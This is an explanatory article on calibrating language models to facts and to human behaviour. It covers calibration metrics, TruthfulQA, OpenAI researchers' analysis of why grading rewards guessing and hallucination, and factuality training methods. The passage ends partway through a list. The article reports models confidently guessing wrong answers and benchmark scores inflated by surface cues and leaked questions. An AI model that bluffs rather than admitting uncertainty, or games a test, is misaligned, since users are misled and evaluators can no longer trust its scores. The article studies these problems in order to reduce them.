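# Calibrating language models to human behaviour and to established facts

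## What it means to calibrate a language model

Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with a standard and adjusting it until they match. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. No single standard exists for its output, so developers and researchers use both established facts and records of human behaviour, meaning what people choose, believe and say. These two standards coincide where people are right and agree with one another, but a model cannot match both where people hold false beliefs or disagree.

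### How developers train a model

Training runs in stages that reward different things, starting with pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. This procedure doesn't measure whether the text is true. If seven documents in ten continue a sentence one way and three continue it another, the model scores best by giving those continuations probabilities of 70% and 30%. The result is a base model, which imitates text well but makes a poor assistant.

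Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers write or collect examples of good answers, and the model learns to reproduce them token by token, as in pretraining, but from a much smaller and more carefully prepared set of texts. Training rewards the model for matching these examples, including any mistakes in them. In preference optimisation, raters choose the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. The model learns to produce more of what raters prefer, and they can prefer an answer for reasons other than its accuracy.

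In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model that predicts raters' preferences. In mathematics or programming, it can come from checking the answer against the ground truth, the answer on record. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scheme, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise. A lucky guess therefore receives the same reward as a sound derivation, and "I don't know" is scored the same as a mistake.

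Companies publish little about how they combine these stages. For GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, the article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* lists only the broad sources of data (the web, licensing partners, users and human trainers) and the use of reinforcement learning to make the model reason before it responds.

### Confidence and correctness

The target of training is whatever a developer wants the model to match. When the target is fact, "calibration" usually means confidence calibration, which requires that 70% of the answers a model gives at 70% confidence be right. This is a property of a set of answers, and it differs from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one expresses low confidence on most of its errors, a user can check those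 answers, but the other is as confident in its errors as in its correct answers.

A model's confidence can mean the probabilities inside it, the percentage it states when asked, or behaviour such as hedging and refusing to answer. The same model may be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another, and ordinary users can judge its confidence only from the text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results in each but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.

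The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). In a hypothetical example, a model answers twenty questions and states its confidence in each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 |
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 |

ECE is the average gap, with each row weighted by its share of the answers: (10/20 × 0.20) + (5/20 × 0) + (5/20 × 0.20) = 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. With real data the stated confidences vary more, so researchers first sort them into bins (Damani and colleagues use ten), and the result depends somewhat on the bin boundaries.

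A worse defect of ECE is that it can be zero even when a model's confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. The model in the table got 12 of 20 questions right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had stated 60% confidence in every answer.

The Brier score can distinguish between policies for stating confidence that have the same ECE. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence, as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.255. Stating 60% throughout would score 0.24, and stating 70%, 60% and 40% for the three groups, which matches their accuracy, would score 0.225. The last two policies both have an ECE of zero.

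The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. Suppose the real chance of being right is p and the forecaster reports q. The expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster with a 70% chance of being right would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it would score better by exaggerating its confidence.

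Log loss is another proper scoring rule. Its penalty is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. A single Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99%, and infinite at 100%. Pretraining applies the same rule to next-token prediction, which helps explain why base models tend to be fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Post-training often makes this calibration worse.

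### Likeness to people

Researchers who calibrate a model to human behaviour want distributional alignment, which means that the spread of the model's answers should match the spread of answers in some group of people. In this case, there may be no correct answer for the model to be confident about.

In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) compared the next words that people and language models give for the same text. They used an existing collection of English passages in which about forty people had each supplied the next word at every point, and they drew many next words from several models. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions. The distance is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the two sets have no words in common. Two halves of the human group differed from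 each other by 0.42 on average, since small samples of people vary. GPT-2 differed from the human answers by 0.64 and the ChatGPT of the time by 0.76.

Expected calibration error (ECE) made GPT-2 look better calibrated than people, even though its predictions did not match their answers well. Measured against the word that actually appeared in the passage, GPT-2 had an error of 0.02 and the human answers had an error of 0.14. ECE treats that one word as correct and counts every other plausible word as an error. The models in this experiment are old, but the objection to ECE does not depend on which models are tested.

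Many human records, especially survey answers, sit on an ordered scale, and total variation distance doesn't account for how far apart the answers on that scale are. On a five-point question, for example, half the respondents might choose 1 and half choose 5. One model always answers 3, and a second answers 2 half the time and 4 half the time. Neither model ever gives an answer that a respondent gave, so both are at the maximum total variation distance of 1, although the second is closer to the respondents. Wasserstein distance measures the least distance, on average, that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. It is two scale points for the first model and one for the second. Comparing averages would not distinguish either model from the respondents, because the average answer is 3 in all three cases.

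### Where the two targets part

Suppose 30% of adults in a country falsely believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A researcher asks a model whether it does, repeating the question in a thousand separate conversations.

A model that matches these people will assert the false claim about 300 times, which gives it a total variation distance of zero from the population and an accuracy of 70%. A model that matches the facts will never assert it, which gives it a distance of 0.3 and an accuracy of 100%. No training can make one model ideal on both measures, because the two targets conflict. Which model is wrong depends on the use, since someone simulating a survey needs the 300 false answers but a patient with sore hands needs correct ones.

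A model that is calibrated to human behaviour can be miscalibrated to established facts. If 70% of people give the true answer to a question, a model that matches them gives that answer a probability of 0.7, which is underconfident when the matter is settled. Over a hundred such questions, the model's most probable answer would be right every time at a stated confidence of 70%, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30.

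A third policy, always giving the majority's answer, gives the true answer here only because the believers are a minority. On any question where they were 60%, it would always give the false answer. The conflict disappears if the question is instead "How many adults believe this?" The true answer is 30%, and a model trained only on facts can give it without asserting the belief.

### TruthfulQA and imitated falsehoods

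*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the source of the knuckles example, contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely, on health, law, conspiracies and other subjects. It tests for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because its training text makes them probable. A closer fit to that text should make imitative falsehoods more common, whereas it should reduce slips in multiplication. Errors about rare facts that no pattern predicts, which OpenAI examines in *Why language models hallucinate*, are also a different kind of failure. To find questions, Lin, Hilton and Evans tried candidates on GPT-3, one of the largest models at the time, and discarded those it reliably answered correctly. That left 437, and they wrote 380 more without testing them.

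An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted as truthful. The best combination of model and instructions was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Its answers were both true and informative on 21% of questions, compared with 87% for the human. Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. For the question of what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was a remark about glass and reflections, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck.

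Smaller models did better partly because their answers were vaguer. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness doesn't help. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question, turning it into ordinary trivia with the same form, larger models did better. Their worse results on the original questions were therefore due to the misconceptions, not the phrasing.

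That trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) reported that the most capable models now often scored highest, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably close to a human baseline. Scores seemed to rise with size even among base models, and chat models scored well above base models of similar general ability, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from post-training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* suggests that larger models are also easier to correct. In a 2026 pilot on one family of models, the number of training examples needed to reduce false answers to a fixed level fell roughly in proportion to the increase in model size, though much of this advantage disappeared when the target was set relative to each model's starting error.

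*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compares 63 base models and reconciles the old trend with the new one. In most families, scores fall with size among the small models, then begin to rise somewhere between 0.12 and 7 billion parameters. Some families trained on carefully selected text show no fall. GPT-3 fits this pattern badly because it had 175 billion parameters and still did worse than its smaller versions, perhaps partly because Lin and colleagues had selected questions that it tended to get wrong.

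By September 2026, *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) described current models as approaching the human baseline on TruthfulQA. It is harder to say how much truthfulness that represents. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) had shown that a few simple rules could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The benchmark's creators replaced that version with a two-choice one, where chance is 50%, and *Judging by the Cover* then reached 68.9% on it using six features of the answers' wording. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones, though this is partly legitimate because "no" is often the right reply to a question that invites a myth. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also notes evidence that the questions have leaked into training data. All these faults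 raise scores, so they cast doubt on the good results of recent models but largely not on the bad results of 2021.

### Consistency

A model is consistent if it gives compatible answers to the same question across rewordings, repeated samples and different users. A consistent model can still be unreliable, because it may repeat the same mistake. When Lin and colleagues reworded their questions as a further check, the scores barely changed, and the models tended to fail regardless of the wording. On some tasks, larger models score below random guessing, which requires a consistent preference for the wrong option. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such cases to a training objective that makes the wrong answers more probable than the right ones.

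In the knuckle example, a model that always answers "arthritis" is perfectly consistent, but its accuracy is zero and its distance from the population is 0.7. The model that matches the population is inconsistent by design, since two of its answers, drawn independently, agree only 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). On a question with one fixed answer, a model that is always right is also consistent, but a consistent model is not necessarily right.

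Inconsistency is more informative than consistency, because contradictory answers cannot all be true. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a test of six models on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. When indirect references replaced the original wording, accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 in both law and ethics. Some of the original correct answers evidently depended on the wording.

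## Why models guess: the analysis of hallucination by OpenAI researchers

The false answers in TruthfulQA come from things people say, but language models also produce falsehoods that nobody has written. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. These errors are hallucinations, plausible false statements that a model presents as fact.

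In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace hallucinations to two causes. Pretraining produces such errors even when the training text contains none, and post-training fails to remove them because developers choose among models with tests that reward guessing. The article appeared in *Nature* seven months after OpenAI released the preprint. Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang did the work at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

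### From writing text to classifying it

The argument about pretraining compares writing valid statements with classifying statements as valid or invalid. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so labelling high-probability texts as valid turns it into a classifier. If that classifier often makes mistakes, the model must also often write invalid statements.

The analysis divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. These sets contain |V| and |E| texts respectively, and "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text comes from a probability distribution p that gives no probability to errors. The pretrained model is another distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates is in E.

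In the classification test, half the examples come from p and are valid, and the other half are errors picked from E with equal chances. The classifier accepts a text if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The share of examples it gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". For any model at all,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration over the group of texts to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|. It is the absolute difference between how often the model generates texts from this group and how often they occur in the training distribution.

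The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error it accepts has a 1/(2|E|) chance of appearing in the test, but the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. Rejecting valid texts that make up a share b of the training distribution adds b/2 to err_iiv. The model must generate rejected texts with a total probability of at least b − δ. The valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since there are no more than |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The other rejected texts it generates are false. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

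Suppose, for example, that the set consists of 365 sentences, each giving a different birthday for the same person, and that the true sentence is missing from the sample of text used in training. With no evidence favouring any date, the model gives each sentence a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is right about every false sentence and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No sentence is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

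Spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, so err_iiv is close to zero and the bound permits a model with almost no errors. A model can also make mistakes because it represents a task badly, even when the information is available. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials, probably in part because it processes tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

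### Facts that appear once

A developer can estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training text without a list of everyone who was ever born. If the developer sets aside one training statement at random, that person's birthday will be missing from the remaining text only if no other statement gives it. The share of training statements whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next question will concern someone whose birthday the text never gives. This estimator goes back to Alan Turing.

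Kalai and colleagues call the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text the singleton rate, sr. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should give a false answer to at least 20% of birthday questions. The errors fall on people whose birthdays never appear in the training text, and the singleton rate estimates their share. A model can memorise a date that appears only once, so it needn't get those birthdays wrong.

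The full statement contains some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. If δ is zero, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 18% when N is 100 million, but only about 8% when N is one million. The familiar "at least 20%" is the value for very large amounts of text.

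The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contains the proof. Its main step is that the training data contain no information about the missing dates, so those dates can be treated as if they were chosen after training. On these questions the classifier can do no better than a coin toss. The supplement also describes a simple procedure that comes close to the bound. It memorises every date in the text and picks a date at random for everyone else, abstaining as often as the text does. It is calibrated, with an error rate of about sr.

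The capitals of countries appear many times in the training data, so their sr is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles fit this pattern less well. Authors and publishers repeat them in many places, so few should appear only once, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is how a neural network stores titles.

Cleaning the training text would not solve the problem, because the theorem already assumes text without errors. Adding many examples of "I don't know" would not solve it either, since the theorem allows any number of abstentions. A calibrated base model learns to abstain as often as abstentions appear in the text, not specifically when it lacks the fact.

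### Two meanings of calibration

A model can escape the bound only if δ is large. Suppose the training text gives a certain person's birthday 80% of the time and "I don't know" the other 20%. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it generates that phrase 100% of the time instead of 20%, so δ is 0.8 and the right-hand side of the inequality is negative. Successful pretraining leaves δ small, because if a model generated its high-rated texts too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor and rescaling would reduce its log loss.

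Kalai and colleagues therefore remark that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here is measured by δ, which compares a model's output with its training text rather than its confidence with its accuracy, so the remark does not conflict with the aim of confidence calibration. The model that always abstains on birthdays is a poor predictor of text, but if a user asked it how likely 3 July was, it could still reply "about 0.3%", and that figure would be right over many such questions.

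Good confidence calibration also does not prevent hallucination. A model that gave only wrong answers would have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0% confidence in each. If all its answers were right and it still stated 0% confidence, its calibration error would be the worst possible. Kalai and colleagues therefore focus on whether a model answers at all.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

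Hallucination is avoidable once training moves beyond imitation. The OpenAI researchers give the example of a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". The second half of their argument is about why developers don't steer their models further in that direction.

Most tests, like the usual reward in reinforcement learning, give one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If two models each know the answers to 600 out of 1,000 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, the one that abstains on those 400 scores 60%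 with no errors. The model that guesses scores about 70% and ranks higher on an accuracy leaderboard, despite making about 300 errors.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the same pattern in real models. One question asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), which introduced the test, grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, though some entries in the answer key are wrong. It describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and does not attempt those it is not confident about, but developers have often reported only the share of correct answers. On that measure, OpenAI's o4-mini scores higher than its later GPT-5-mini, 20.6% to 16.0%. But o4-mini answers 76.8% of the questions wrongly and leaves 2.6% unanswered, while GPT-5-mini answers 20.8%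 wrongly and leaves 63.2% unanswered.

To see how common such grading was, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards used in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an abstention may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Some published tests specifically target hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few of these can't outweigh the many tests on which an honest abstention lowers the score.

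### Stating the penalty in the question

Deducting points for wrong answers is an old way to discourage guessing. The SAT, the US college admissions test, once did this, and India's engineering entrance exams have too. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that the model can read it. They call this an "open rubric", and use "closed rubric" for a question that leaves the scoring unstated.

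Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. A model with a probability p of being right expects p − L(1 − p) points from answering. This is positive when p exceeds the threshold t = L/(1 + L). Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. (The preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

At L = 3, the expected score for giving an answer with 80% confidence is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70% confidence it is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. Giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for an abstention leads to the same decisions, and some people find that version easier to follow.

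The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the capacity of a lift. If a test doesn't state its penalty, whether a cautious or a bold model scores better depends on the penalty chosen. If the test does state it, a single model can do best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. OpenAI calls this behavioural calibration. A researcher can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across penalties, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

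Stating the scoring rule reversed the order of OpenAI's two small models. When told that only right answers counted and that they should always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of SimpleQA questions correctly and o4-mini answered 20.2%. Earlier, o4-mini had led because it guessed more often.

### The case study on four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In the simple method they chose, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. In February 2026 they ran this check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

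Each cell in the table below gives the result without the check, then with it. The first two columns come from questions with no stated scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, stated L = 0 | Score, stated L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
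| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

Without a stated rule, the check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties.

Part of that result comes from the design. At L = 0 the instructions forbid abstaining, so the check instead picked the better of the two answers. A penalty of 1 also favours the check even when the question doesn't mention the penalty. With the penalty unstated, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Better evidence for stating the penalty is that doing so raised scores without any check. At L = 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

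The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they remained strongly overconfident. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9.

### Limits and objections

The theorem assumes idealised data. Real training text contains errors, people can state a fact in many ways, and users' questions differ from the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect each of these differences to raise the error rate, so the theorem's lower bound should still hold. The assumption that facts are arbitrary is a more serious limitation. If a model can partly infer an answer from other information, such as someone's nationality from their surname, the singleton rate overstates the errors it must make. Kalai and colleagues say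 an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

The theorem also holds for the assistants that people use, but post-training can make δ large, and then the bound no longer requires any errors. The explanation of why these assistants still hallucinate therefore depends on the argument about incentives. That argument is plausible, and the survey of benchmarks supports it. But the case study compares ways of using finished models, so it doesn't show that a model trained under open rubrics would hallucinate less.

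In a small experiment reported in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, with a reward equivalent to an error penalty. The stated thresholds were 60%, 75% and 90% in training and 65% and 85% in testing. None of their changes to the reinforcement learning gave a consistent gain. A separate component that learned to predict whether the original model's answers were right did better. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, it raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, it still scored worse than always abstaining. Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, so the result is weak evidence of what a large laboratory could achieve,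 but it does suggest that the right incentive is not enough by itself.

Search tools reduce hallucination by supplying facts that the model never learned. OpenAI reports that some models reach nearly 100% on SimpleQA. But search can fail, and some questions have answers that can't be found, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. Right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing in those cases. Search also does little to prevent errors such as miscounting letters.

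Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination can never be eliminated. They list all possible models and inputs, then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's output on the first input, the second model's output on the second input, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one input. They also use the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it in every case, so a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong infinitely often.

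Neither proof accepts abstaining as a correct response. The first would count "I don't know" as an output that differs from the truth, and the second permits only yes and no. They show that no model can answer every question correctly, which OpenAI also says. The dispute is over whether declining to answer counts as a failure. It does for Mohsin and colleagues, who regard a refusal as a sign of incompleteness, but it doesn't if the aim is to avoid false statements. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) also noted disagreement over what a hallucination is. The theorem itself doesn't depend on a particular definition, since it holds for any set of texts that one chooses to call errors.

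Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that good behaviour under a stated penalty may not carry over to ordinary conversation, because users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. Their scheme also has only three outcomes, so it has no category for a hedged answer, a biography with one wrong date among fifty right ones, or a stated level of confidence, which other researchers reward directly in training.

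### Scores in late 2026

The most informative current figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The test covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of L = 1. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero. During 2026, it listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but Claude Fable 5.2 still reached 67.

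Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly, and gave no full answer to the remaining 9%. Wrong answers therefore made up more than half of the responses that weren't correct, a share Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%, but neither was in the top three for accuracy or net score. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the third lowest, 8%. A model with very little knowledge can achieve a low hallucination rate by abstaining on almost every question.

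Newer models do not always abstain more often than older ones. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, a document that describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A comparison based only on accuracy would have shown an improvement. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes an internal hallucination test, but Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the card gives barely any details about the test, not even the number of questions.

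## Training on checked facts: five methods and an attempt to reproduce them

A penalty for wrong answers works well when each question has a known short answer. A biography or an explanation of a disease may contain forty statements, some true and some false, and no answer key covers them all. Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check one model-written biography, so researchers have automated the checking and trained models on the verdicts. The published gains are large, but Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five of the methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and could not fully reproduce any of them.

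### Checking an answer claim by claim

The methods for long answers follow the same steps. A model writes an answer, and a second language model splits it into claims that each contain one piece of information. A search program looks for passages about each claim on the web or in an encyclopedia. A checker, usually another language model, then decides whether those passages support the claim. If the checker finds support for S of an answer's T claims, the answer's factual precision is S/T, and this share becomes the training signal. Suppose a model writes that Yo-Yo Ma is a flautist who was born in Paris in 1951. The birthplace is right, but Ma plays the cello and was born in 1955, so the precision is one third.

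Researchers often use three programs for this job. FActScore checks biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE extends the idea to other subjects, rewrites vague references such as "he", and discards claims that don't bear on the question. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle and checks them by searching the web. It has no relevance check because its developers thought SAFE's discarded too many checkable claims.

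Precision alone favours short answers, since an answer whose only claim is true scores 100%. Many researchers therefore also report the number of supported claims, S, or calculate recall as S/K, capped at 1, where K is the number of true claims they expect in a good answer. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K = 20, an answer with 10 supported claims out of 25 has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.44.

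### FactTune

The approach goes back to FactTune, the method Tian, Mitchell and colleagues described in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They had a small Llama model, one of Meta's open models, write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people, then scored each biography with FActScore. Whenever two biographies of the same person had different scores, the higher-scoring one became the preferred answer for direct preference optimisation (DPO), giving up to 45 training pairs per person.

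The test used biographies of 59 other people. With Llama-2 7B, false claims per biography fell from 5.2 after supervised fine-tuning alone to 2.0 after FactTune, while correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1. On medical questions, false claims fell from 6.8 to 3.5 per answer.

A variant of FactTune scores claims without an encyclopedia. It turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers from a model, and scores the claim by the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The reasoning is that a model's answers tend to vary more when it hasn't learned the fact. This variant reached a precision of 85% on biographies, compared with 90% for the Wikipedia version and 70% for supervised fine-tuning alone.

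Tian and colleagues also paid people to check the output of an older Llama model against Wikipedia. In these checks, FactTune raised the share of correct facts from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. Few later studies in this line include a human check of the gains, so this is some of the best evidence that such training can improve factual accuracy and not just scores from an automatic checker, though it covers only two narrow tasks and one small model.

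### Facts that are new to the model

A simpler idea is to fine-tune a model on text that is already accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama-2 7B in *FLAME*. When the model could consult retrieved documents, 55.4% of the claims in its biographies were correct, compared with 39.1% without documents. They fine-tuned the model on the biographies written with documents, then tested it without documents. In that test, 35.7% of its claims were correct, compared with 37.9% when they fine-tuned it on the biographies it had written without documents.

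The damage was greater with DPO when the document-based biographies served as the preferred answers and the unaided ones as the rejected answers. Precision fell to 23.5%, and the model made 35 false claims per biography instead of 22. Ranking the model's own biographies by FActScore, as FactTune does, raised precision to 41.6%. The document-based biographies probably lowered precision because they contained facts the model had never learned, so training on them taught it to write such details whether or not it knew them.

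*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) extended this by comparing sources of training text for three small models. One source was Wikipedia. Another was the model's own writing, without the claims that Wikipedia didn't support. A third was the model's own writing filtered by a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true. Each training example had the same number of claims in every condition, because shorter answers tend to be more accurate.

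Mistral-7B's precision on biographies was 54.9% after training on Wikipedia, 69.5% after training on its own text filtered with Wikipedia, and 76.6% after training on its own text filtered with the probe. The probe-filtered text contained more errors than the other two training sets but produced the most accurate model. The original model's precision was 29.6%, but it wrote about 63 claims per biography and almost never declined. After training, it wrote about ten and declined nearly a third of the time, so comparing the trained models with each other is more informative. The method still depends on outside evidence, because the probe learned from the verdicts of a checker that compared claims with Wikipedia.

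### Five training signals

FLAME, the method that Lin, Gao and colleagues built on their pilot study, keeps unfamiliar facts out of training. A model first sorts instructions into those that call for facts and those that don't, such as a request for a story. For the factual ones, supervised fine-tuning uses the model's own answers instead of human ones. DPO then trains on pairs ranked by factual precision as well as the usual pairs ranked by helpfulness. With Llama-2 70B, precision on biographies was 5.6 points higher than after standard training. A judge model preferred FLAME's answers to those of the standard model 51.2% of the time, so the gain in precision did not seem to make the answers less helpful.

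Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, train on individual sentences as well as whole answers. They use KTO, a form of preference optimisation that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer instead of pairs of answers. An answer is good if its F1@100 is above the model's own average, and a sentence is good if the precision of its claims is above a threshold. The total loss is L = L_KTO + λ·L_fKTO, where L_fKTO is the sentence-level loss and λ is its weight. *Mask-DPO* (2025) similarly refines training on pairs, so that the model learns only from the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the wrong sentences of the rejected one.

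The other three methods use reinforcement learning. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, on questions with a known answer. Their reward has three parts:

- +1 if the output has the required format and −1 if it doesn't;
- +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer;
- the share of facts in the written reasoning that a knowledge base supports.

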